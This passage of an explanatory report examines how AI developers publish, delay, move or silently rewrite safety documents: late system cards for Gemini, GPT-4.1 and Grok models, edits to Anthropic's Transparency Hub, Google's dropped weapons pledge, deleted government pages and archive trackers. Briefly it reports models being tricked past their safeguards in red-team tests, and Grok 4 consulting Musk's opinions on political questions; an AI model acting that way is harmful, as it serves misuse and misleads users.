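### Which practices are becoming standard?

Publishing a card with each major model is the most established practice at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to keep publishing test findings with each frontier model release. For major deployments, the framework itself commits OpenAI to disclosing the scope of the tests, the results for each tracked kind of risk and the reasons for the decision to release. For a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also promises information about its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this, for instance to protect its intellectual property.

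Anthropic and OpenAI also each have a hub page. Anthropic's is organized around its practices and pledges, and links to the model documents. OpenAI's deployment hub is organized by model, and readers have to work out for themselves how a particular card relates to the Seoul commitments.

All twelve frameworks in the METR study contain a policy on updates, but the study gives version numbers only for Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. The other nine may have version numbers inside the documents.

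Regular risk reports like Anthropic's seem to be the least widely adopted kind of safety document. OpenAI's nearest equivalent appears to be a commitment in its compliance framework to decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. Because OpenAI releases models frequently, the last exception could apply quite often. Readers would then get a report on the new model instead of an updated assessment of the old one, which many people might still be using.

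### The OECD's shared portal

A shared location could solve some of these problems, because every company would answer the same questions in the same order on a website that none of them controls. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a portal of this kind. Developers use it to report how they apply the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, the G7's 2023 initiative on advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted reports.

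Anthropic and OpenAI have used the portal differently. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Anthropic answers several questions by referring readers to sections of its own Transparency Hub. For example, it refers them to the hub for the latest information on how it promotes data quality and reduces harmful bias. OpenAI gives more of its answer in the entry itself. Its entry, on a page headed OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, says that more than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, probed GPT-4o before its launch, and links to OpenAI's website for details.

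Anthropic's approach avoids repetition, and the company probably doesn't have to keep two accounts of the same practice consistent. But it loses much of the benefit of a shared portal, because readers can't compare the companies' answers side by side if one of them is a link. The linked content also changes whenever Anthropic edits its hub.

Some of the pointers are already out of date. Anthropic's report answers a question about testing in secure environments by referring readers to "Security During External Testing", under "Security and Privacy". By July 2026 Anthropic had renamed the section "Cybersecurity During External Testing" and put it under "Cybersecurity & Privacy". Readers could still find the section easily, but its text may no longer be the answer Anthropic originally gave.

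The PDF version of the report, which the OECD also hosts, has the same references. It refers readers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. That reference will also become outdated, but at least it names a specific document, so a reader who finds it can see what Anthropic was relying on.

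## What happens when a safety document is late or never appears?

Many developers missed their own deadline for publishing a safety framework, and several have released leading models days or weeks before the system card. Until the card appeared, people could use the model but could not see what the developer's safety tests had found. For the developers, the only consequence was usually critical press coverage.

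### The Seoul deadline

The sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, which gave them until 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten had not met at least one part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

Some of the ten companies had published something; xAI, for example, had a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early version of its public list, names seven other signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but METR listed neither among the published frameworks.

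01.AI, Minimax and Nvidia have a better excuse than the rest because they were not among the original sixteen signatories, and the UK government added new names to its page only on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Nvidia has since published a framework. The other eight companies were still missing from METR's count in December 2025, nineteen months after six of them had made the promise as original signatories.

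Some of these companies may not build models capable enough to pose severe risks, but they signed the promise and owed the public an explanation if they changed their approach. Even a short statement that a company builds no frontier models would let readers check that claim against its products.

xAI met the deadline only in a formal sense. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version followed in August, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the Midas Project's findings. A placeholder supplies neither the thresholds nor the planned responses that the Seoul text asks for. A draft is also easy to disown, because the company can say that it had not yet adopted the rule in question.

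For six months, then, critics had no settled rules against which to judge xAI's conduct. The August version gave them some, and by the end of September an outside watchdog had pointed out that a new xAI coding model violated the policy, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

### Models released before their system cards

It is harder to show that a system card is late, because neither the White House pledges nor the Seoul commitments set a date for reports on individual models. Industry custom is a better standard, since the leading developers normally publish a card when they release the model. The five releases below departed from that custom.

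| Model | Public release | First card covering it | Gap | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Experimental release; report "forthcoming" |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | At least 8 days | None from xAI; an adviser said it had run tests |
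| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro card, February 2026 | 7 days | Tests of the earlier model applied |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | None reported |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "experimental" release

In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as "our most intelligent AI model" but labelled the release "experimental". According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, anyone could use the model for free.

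Google published no safety results that day. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published a model card, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

The first card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out on 16 April. It was six pages long, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025). In it, Google put off its detailed technical report until the 2.5 models were generally available and promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, one of them "coming soon". The longer report seems to have appeared in late June, three months after the model's release, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan,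 2025).

This timetable only makes sense if the March release was a kind of trial, and the pledges do not exempt trials. The White House text covers significant public releases, and a model that anyone can use for free is a public release in any ordinary sense. Google would also struggle to argue that the model was too weak to be covered, because it had announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google's best defence is that the card, which arrived after 22 days, was late by the industry's standards but missed no explicit deadline, because nobody had set one.

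The labels were also easy to change. Google's April card called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". A later version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, renamed that model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and used the preview name for a newer model. If the duty to publish depends on the label, a developer can choose when the duty begins.

For those 22 days, the public had no test results for a model that was arguably the most capable available, and did not know whether a government body had tested it. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but in April it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked about this one. In the Seoul text, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google could have kept that promise by saying that no government had been involved,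 but not by leaving the question unanswered.

The delay may also have set a pattern for later models. A Google spokesperson said the company would publish its fuller report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, worried that Google might therefore stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity. Kahn and Nolan report that these versions can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

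OpenAI had done the same earlier in 2025, when it released Deep Research, a tool that investigates questions online, weeks before publishing its card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* treats Google's case as more serious, partly because OpenAI had given the newsletter some information about its tests on request. That helped the newsletter's readers, but a private answer to one journalist is a poor substitute for a public document.

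### GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model"

An OpenAI spokesperson said there would be no separate system card for GPT-4.1 because it "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Nolan reports that OpenAI argued its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

This explanation fits the wording of the pledges better than Google's does, at least on one reading. If the "current industry frontier" in the White House pledge moves as new models come out, the pledge did not cover GPT-4.1, since OpenAI itself had stronger models. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the pledge almost certainly covered an improved successor to GPT-4. The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI published its own promise to release test findings with each frontier model, but this was no stricter, because it let OpenAI decide which releases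 counted.

The trouble with this rule is that a model can create new risks without being its developer's best. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on a benchmark of software tasks in OpenAI's internal testing. OpenAI later offered GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, so it was hardly a minor product.

Outsiders tried to supply the missing safety results. CyberScoop reported on tests by SplxAI, a red-teaming company, in which GPT-4.1 slipped past its safeguards and let people misuse it on purpose about three times as often as the previous model did. One test by a company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses is fairly weak evidence, but without a card, readers had no misuse results from OpenAI to compare it with.

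### Grok 4's unpublished tests

xAI launched Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). The company had not signed the White House pledges, but it had signed the Seoul commitments. Eight days later it had published no card and had not answered Fortune's questions about whether one existed, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

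The only explanation came from Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI. He denied that the company had skipped safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he did not give the results.

If Hendrycks was right, xAI may have kept its Seoul promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it. It had not kept its separate promise to report publicly. In Nolan's account, neither Hendrycks nor xAI invoked the Seoul text's exceptions for dangerous information and commercial secrets, and neither exception seems likely to cover an entire card.

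Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". He pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, or whether the results called for more safeguards. They also could not compare the release with xAI's own rules, because its framework was still a draft in July.

Users discovered some of Grok 4's faults themselves, including that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI publicly explained the cause, changed the model's instructions and shared the details on GitHub, a site for publishing code. This transparency was useful, but anyone could see the fault by asking the right question. Ordinary users are much less likely to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is a large part of the reason for publishing test results.

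### The Deep Think dispute

Google had published evaluations in the case of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning tasks, but there was disagreement about whether they covered the model people were using. The updated version of 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new safety results with the update, although it had issued a separate card for an earlier version (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025).

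Google's framework called for evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google's additional tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

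A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. Google DeepMind's product page now calls the February version *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. The spokesperson's first answer therefore appears to have been wrong. For seven days, subscribers had been using an unannounced model while Google referred critics to tests of its predecessor.

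According to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its first statement but still held that its framework did not require new tests. This position is difficult to defend because the wording Gallagher quotes concerns gains in performance, so it would have applied even if the underlying model had stayed the same. A rise from 31.1% to 84.6% is also hard to call immaterial.

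Google could have made a more technical argument based on the "safety buffer" described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the higher critical level. That might justify releasing an update between rounds, though Google also says it tests whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. The buffer could not have covered cyberattacks, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for them.

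Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong issue. He argued that a model's abilities now depend on how much computing power it uses when it runs, and that anyone willing to build a system that used more could already go well beyond Deep Think. He wanted developers to measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing and good supporting software. If they did, he thought, releasing a mode like Deep Think would probably make little difference to safety.

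This is a good argument for changing how developers test models, but it does not excuse the missing results. As thezvi replied, if users could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way from the start, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. Brown was also writing when people still believed the underlying model was unchanged.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card eventually included results for Deep Think mode. Google reported that the model had not reached a critical level in any of the five risk areas the company tests. After accounting for running costs, Google found that the model did considerably worse in cybersecurity with Deep Think than without it. These findings support Google's claim that the update was safe to launch, though readers have only a short summary of them.

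They give much less support to the claim that the old evaluations applied. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score, adjusted for human performance, was 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The new model also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (roughly, how well a model understands its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. Someone who relied on the Gemini 3 Pro results would have underestimated the new model in both areas. Google dates the card and its results only to "February 2026", so readers cannot tell from the card whether the company had finished the evaluation by the 12th.

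Google published a new version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update makes it easier to understand when and how Google reassesses new versions of a model. The dispute may have contributed to this change, but the commentary links the change to Google's legal obligations.

### A late card in 2026: Grok 4.5

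xAI had begun to issue fuller cards by the spring of 2026. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, the company covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. But when the company, now trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), there was again no card, according to a newsletter, *Model Drop*. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July.

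Six days is a short delay compared with Google's in 2025, but the card contained information that could have helped businesses decide on the first day whether to use the model. With its standard safeguards off, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on a test of building working exploits for known software vulnerabilities, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 73.7%. More reassuringly, SpaceXAI reported that the finished model complied with only 0.73% of the requests it should refuse when testers tried to trick it.

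By then, the missing report raised a legal question as well as one about a voluntary promise. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* mentions The Midas Project's argument that the missing report may have broken California law.

### Did outside pressure produce the documents?

A developer that publishes a safety document after complaints may have been about to publish it anyway. A week before Fortune's article came out, and two weeks before the model card did, Google told Fortune that its Gemini 2.5 Pro report was "forthcoming". Being asked about the report may have led Google to publish sooner, but the dates don't show whether it did.

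GPT-4.1 is a better test of whether criticism works, because OpenAI had ruled out a card in advance. Researchers criticised the decision, and Nolan, writing more than four months later, mentions the refusal but no later card. This is only one case, but it suggests that criticism does little when a developer has decided not to publish and can interpret the pledges to support that decision.

Critics had more success getting statements from companies. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that AISI and other outside testers had checked the Gemini 2.5 models, a detail it had not given Fortune in April. It did not say when, so readers still could not tell whether AISI had tested them before the release. The lawmakers had also asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use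 a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. Google answered that it was already meeting its commitments.

The Deep Think correction also followed questions from outside Google. If nobody had asked which evaluations applied, Google might never have made the claim it then had to correct. But outside pressure of this kind depends on someone knowing the framework well enough to notice a gap within days of a release.

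Legal deadlines seem to have had more effect on frameworks than the Seoul deadline did. The Midas Project faulted Meta and xAI in February 2025, and the Future of Life Institute later found that both were among the companies expanding their frameworks ahead of compliance dates. In April 2025, Bankston argued that if developers kept falling short of their voluntary commitments, lawmakers would have to write transparency rules that companies could not avoid. But SpaceXAI published the card for Grok 4.5 six days late, even though California's rules had been in force for six months when the model launched.

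## What happens when a safety page is removed, moved or rewritten?

Developers and governments sometimes remove, move or reword safety documents without telling anyone. Some changes are deliberate, and others are side effects of a website redesign or a new administration. In the best-documented case, Anthropic removed the White House pledges of July 2023 from its Transparency Hub without notice. Within hours of the first report, it told the press that it still stood by the pledges, and they were back on the page by August 2025.

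### Five ways to lose a document

When a browser requests a web address, the server returns whatever the site's owner has put there, along with a status code: 200 if there is a page to show, 404 if there is none, and 301 to redirect the browser to a different address. No status code indicates that a page has changed since last month.

| Fault | How it usually arises | What a reader sees | What readers can still recover |
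|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted page | The owner takes the page down | An error message | The text, if somebody saved it |
| Dead link | A redesign, merger or renaming changes the address | The same error message | Often everything, since the document may be elsewhere on the site |
| Redirect to a general page | The owner retires a page and points its address at a home page or hub | A working page without the document | The text, if somebody saved it |
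| Replaced file | The owner uploads a new version at the old address | A normal document, perhaps with a new date | The old version, if the owner or somebody else kept it |
| Silent edit | The owner changes some of the wording and gives no notice | A normal page | The change, if somebody compares two saved copies |

An error page looks the same whether the developer has withdrawn the document or only moved it, so it is worth searching the rest of the site before accusing the developer of withdrawing it. A redirect to a general page is more confusing because the link seems to work, and software that looks for broken links usually won't flag it.

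Replaced files and silent edits are harder to spot because the links still work. A developer can avoid overwriting a file by putting a date in each file name, but pages that link to the old file keep sending readers there until someone changes the link. In its hub of 28 August 2025, Anthropic linked its description of the Responsible Scaling Policy to a file with the date 15 October 2024 in its name. That version was no longer in force, because Anthropic had issued version 2.2 in May 2025.

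The references to the hub in Anthropic's entry on the OECD portal now lead to newer text than the company had in mind. For example, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains how the company classifies risks by pointing to the hub's "Risk Identification" section. In both saved copies of the hub from 2025, that section describes thresholds in two areas, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI research. By July 2026 Anthropic had rewritten it around a longer list that includes misaligned AI systems, sabotage and harmful manipulation.

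### How common are dead links?

Pages across the web disappear quite often. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center took a random sample of just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, covering each year from 2013 to 2023. When Pew checked in October 2023, a quarter of the pages were no longer available, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. Pew also found at least one broken link on 21% of the government pages it examined.

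These figures are only a rough guide to safety pages. The sample includes abandoned blogs and defunct shops, so a large AI company with paid web staff probably loses fewer pages than average. But Pew tested whether an address still worked, so it would not have detected a rewritten page, even if every sentence had changed.

Documented cases of dead links on developers' own safety pages are rare. There seem to be no published reports of a safety document lost in a merger or rebranding, although name changes like xAI's to SpaceXAI tend to break links. Developers may maintain these pages well, or nobody may have checked, since dead links are rarely newsworthy and a company can fix one in minutes once someone complains.

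One address changed between the saved copies of Anthropic's hub. In August 2025, the link to the "System Trust and Reporting" page used the page's earlier name, Platform Security. By January 2026, the address matched the new title, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic continue upholding these principles*. Readers who click the old link in the August PDF depend on Anthropic to keep forwarding them. Keeping a link forwarded is easy, but companies often forget to do it when they next redesign their sites.

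### Anthropic's missing White House pledges

People of Color in Tech (2025) reported on 6 March that the Midas Project had noticed the change to Anthropic's hub and described it in posts on X. The page was previously called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". Anthropic had deleted the pledges the week before, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, a version of a TechCrunch report. The missing pledges included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* adds that Anthropic appeared to have given no notice.

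Anthropic did not answer TechCrunch's first request for comment, but sent a statement several hours after the article came out: "We remain committed to the voluntary AI commitments established under the Biden Administration." It said the hub still reflected its progress on them, and promised to add a section directly citing where its work matched the pledges, "to prevent further confusion".

Deleting the pledges from a web page would have been a poor way for Anthropic to drop them. The Midas Project pointed out that the pledges had no expiry date and did not depend on who was president. The White House text does let them lapse once regulation covers substantially the same issues, but no American law did so in early 2025. All Global News notes that several AI companies had also confirmed after the November 2024 election that their commitments were unchanged.

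The timing made people suspicious. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and Anthropic and OpenAI both had or wanted government contracts. OpenAI had recently taken down a page about its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, though it and other companies denied changing policies under political pressure.

A clumsy reorganisation seems the more likely explanation. Anthropic left up a second set of pledges made with the same administration, on image-based sexual abuse. A company trying to hide its links with Biden would presumably have removed those too. Anthropic had also renamed the page. But this is a guess, and Anthropic gave no reason for the deletion in its statement.

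The practical harm was small, mainly because other people had copies. The government's text was on an archive site, and the Seoul commitments, which stayed on the hub, repeat most of the same promises. The harm would have been larger for a pledge that existed only on Anthropic's website.

### Comparing three versions of the hub

The hub has notes on related pledges at the end of most sections and a numbered list of pledges at the bottom. The table below compares the two copies saved as PDFs with the July 2026 version. For July 2026, it covers only the notes, not the numbered list.

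| Pledge | Copy dated 19 November 2024 | Copy dated 28 August 2025 | Notes in the version of 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | List and notes | List and notes | Named |
| Seoul commitments | List and notes | List and notes | Named |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | List and notes | List and notes | Named |
| White House pledges of July 2023 | List only | List only | Not named |
| Munich accord on elections | List and notes | List and notes | Named |
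| Thorn's child-safety principles | List and notes | List and notes | Named |
| White House pledges on image-based sexual abuse | List and notes | List and notes | Named |
| Christchurch Call, on terrorist content | List and notes | List and notes | Named |
| Trusted Tech Alliance | Absent | Absent | Named |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact | Absent | Absent | Named |

Both saved copies from 2025 and before include the White House pledges, fourth in a list of eight. Neither copy shows the hub while the pledges were missing, and the evidence for that version comes from the Midas Project.

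The "last updated" date on the older copy, 19 November 2024, is also misleading. The copy describes Anthropic's Economic Index as already launched, and the July 2026 version dates that launch to February 2025, so someone must have edited the page after 19 November without changing the date. The copy could come from the short period between the launch and the deletion of the pledges, or from after Anthropic restored them. If it comes from after the restoration, the date also stayed the same when Anthropic removed the pledges and when it put them back.

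Anthropic seems to have only partly kept its promise of a section citing where its work matched the pledges. By August 2025 the pledges were on the list, which Anthropic introduces as a summary with links to the full documents. But none of the notes mentions the pledges, so readers still can't tell from the hub which practices are meant to fulfil, for example, the pledge on bias research. Anthropic could have fixed this by adding the words "White House commitments" to half a dozen existing notes.

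The list in the July 2026 version is harder to preserve. Saved text from Anthropic's page, now called *Voluntary Commitments*, includes the list's heading and introduction but not its entries. It therefore doesn't show whether the 2023 pledges are still there, and it wouldn't show if Anthropic removed them again. Readers have to check the live page, and proof for later would require a saved image with the entries visible.

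### What else changed on the hub

The saved copies also show edits that received much less attention than the White House pledges, though some of them matter more. In the older copy, Anthropic says that it publishes a model card or addendum "with each new model release". By August 2025, the promise covered each new model family. A family can include several models released months apart, so the new wording could allow Anthropic to issue far fewer cards. Google similarly said in 2025 that it would publish its fuller report once per family. The child-safety section of Anthropic's older copy already used the narrower wording, so the edit may simply have removed an inconsistency, though it did so in the company's favour.

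Another edit removed a sentence that helped readers see how Anthropic was keeping its Seoul commitments. Signatories at Seoul promised to set thresholds at the point where risks would become intolerable. Anthropic used to explain that a model beyond its thresholds, if stored under existing safeguards, would present "intolerable levels of risk". By August 2025, Anthropic had dropped this explanation and said only that the thresholds corresponded to different levels of required protection.

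The largest reversal concerns personal data. In the older copy, Anthropic promised not to train its models by default on what users typed, including users of the free version. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic says that customers can opt out of training through their account settings, which implies that training is now the default for some of them. Anthropic announced this change when it revised its consumer terms in August 2025, but nothing on the hub shows that the new rule replaced a stricter one.

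One smaller edit changed "We work with" outside testers to "we have worked with" them, which no longer commits Anthropic to continuing. But Anthropic also added a description of how staff can report safety concerns, including an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and later a paragraph on its risk reports. Most of the changes look like ordinary maintenance, but without a change log, it is hard to tell which edits weaken a promise.

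The hub has sometimes lagged behind the policy it describes. When Longterm Wiki fetched the page on 20 March 2026, it was marked as last updated on 29 January and still listed the old thresholds. Anthropic had replaced the policy more than three weeks before the fetch, dropping a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. For those weeks, the hub described a stronger policy than the one in force. Its section on the policy also did not mention the compliance framework that Anthropic had published in December.

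The policy itself is better protected against casual changes. A spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed to a rule that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That rule doesn't cover the shorter summary on the hub, which many more people are likely to read.

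### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google published a revised version without the list. It announced the update but did not say that it had removed the list.

James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a blog post about the revision the same day, and Google added a note to its 2018 announcement directing readers to the current principles. Manyika and Hassabis argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security, which hints at the reason for the change. They did not mention that the weapons pledge had been removed, which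 journalists discovered by comparing the two versions.

The comparison was easy because the 2018 announcement, with the original list, stayed online, so it is clear what Google promised and when it stopped. But someone who reads only the revised principles will find general language about human oversight, international law and human rights, and no sign that the principles once included a flat prohibition.

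Google gave more notice than Anthropic had, but its change was more serious because it ended a commitment that had been on its website for more than six years. Anthropic removed a list of pledges but said it still intended to honor them.

A notice that a document has changed is therefore of limited use unless it identifies the change. OpenAI's appendix to the second version of its Preparedness Framework is a better example because it records that persuasion is no longer a tracked risk, and Google could have identified its own change in one sentence.

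### Government pages that disappeared

Governments also publish records of developers' promises, and those records can be less stable than the companies' own. When a new American president takes office, the White House starts a new website and the National Archives preserves the old one unchanged, so the White House text of the July 2023 pledges is no longer at its original address.

This is one of the least worrying ways to lose a page, because the change happens on a known date, it affects every document on the site, and the archive preserves the original wording. Even so, in early March 2025, neither the live White House website nor Anthropic's hub listed Anthropic's White House pledges.

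Other organisations had also recorded the announcement. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a same-day summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), names the seven companies and lists their pledges under headings such as making products safe before release. This would be enough to prove who signed and when, but it would be less useful in a dispute about what the pledges cover, because that depends on a few words in the scope clause that a summary can easily leave out.

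A Commerce Department page disappeared much faster. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let government scientists test new models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that six days later, on the afternoon of 11 May, the link to the announcement produced the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page". The link later redirected to the website of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that runs the tests.

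The redirect made the loss harder to notice, because readers who clicked the link now arrived at a government website, whereas on the Monday afternoon they could tell that something was missing. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, that site had general information about CAISI's programme but not the details of the testing arrangement. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions, and Reuters could not establish why the page had gone.

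The deletion is weak evidence about the agreements. The Next Web cautions that the programme had not necessarily ended, since CAISI was still operating. It also predicts that people will take the deletion as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Disagreement is possible, but so are more ordinary explanations. For example, officials may have decided to keep all such announcements on CAISI's own site and then failed to put this one there.

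Copies of the announcement survive because trade websites routinely republish government press releases. According to the copy in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". The announcement also describes the agreements as building on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect new instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

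Reuters' summary differs slightly from the press release. Reuters says the companies promised to hand over new models before releasing them, which sounds like a duty on the companies, whereas the press release describes what CAISI will do. If xAI, for example, released a model without giving CAISI access first, it would have broken the promise Reuters describes, but it could argue from the press release that it had never promised to submit every model. Only the agreements could settle this, since a press release is at best a summary of them.

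In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). This makes a deliberate decision to publish less seem somewhat more likely, though the account relies on unnamed sources and doesn't mention the deleted page. If the account is right, outsiders have lost not only an announcement but also the government's own test results, which were one of the few checks on what developers write in their system cards. Outsiders also can't look up saved copies of reports that were never published.

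The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to many federal records, but nobody has a similar right to a private company's deleted pages. A reader who wants one has to hope that the company kept it, that someone else saved a copy, or that a prosecutor or litigant can force the company to hand it over. Even with a right to federal records, requesters may not get them. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the act for documents about the Trump administration's voluntary AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The group can presumably go back to court.

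## How do outsiders keep a record of what was promised?

Outsiders rely on trackers, which are projects that save dated copies of developers' policies or check them for changes. Trackers work well on ordinary web pages at fixed addresses, but less well on PDFs and on text that appears only when a reader clicks something. Most trackers of AI safety documents are small, and one of the better-known ones has stopped.

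### How a tracker works

Most of the steps below come from Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts*, part of the manual for a free program that tracks changes to the terms of online services.

1. A person gives the program a web address and marks the part of the page that contains the relevant text.
2. The program fetches the page on a schedule, often several times a day, and saves a complete copy with the date and time.
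3. It extracts the text from that copy. It leaves out menus, footers, cookie banners and advertisements, and filters out details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links.
4. It stores the text with the date and, in many systems, a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does.
5. It compares the new text with the previous version. If they differ, it records a new version and marks the words that changed.
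6. A person reads the marked words and judges whether the change matters.

The commercial tracker ConductAtlas uses a common type of hash called SHA-256, according to its *How the archive is captured and verified*. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. If today's hash matches yesterday's, the file hasn't changed and the two versions don't need to be compared.

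If the hashes differ, the program still has to find what changed. Programmers call the result a diff. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Binoc* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing datasets, gives an example where the output shows that a score in the first row went from 85 to 92, which is much more useful than a notice that the file is different.

Saving the complete copy in step 2 is a precaution in case someone marks the wrong part of the page. The program may then miss important text for months, but it can still extract that text from the saved copies.

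A hash can't prove that the tracker copied the page honestly or on the date it claims. A critic needs a second copy from somebody else to check that, which is why ConductAtlas adds a reference to an independent archive where one exists. A tracker that checks a page twice a day can date a change only to within about twelve hours, and it will miss a sentence that the developer deletes and restores between two checks.

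### A false alarm

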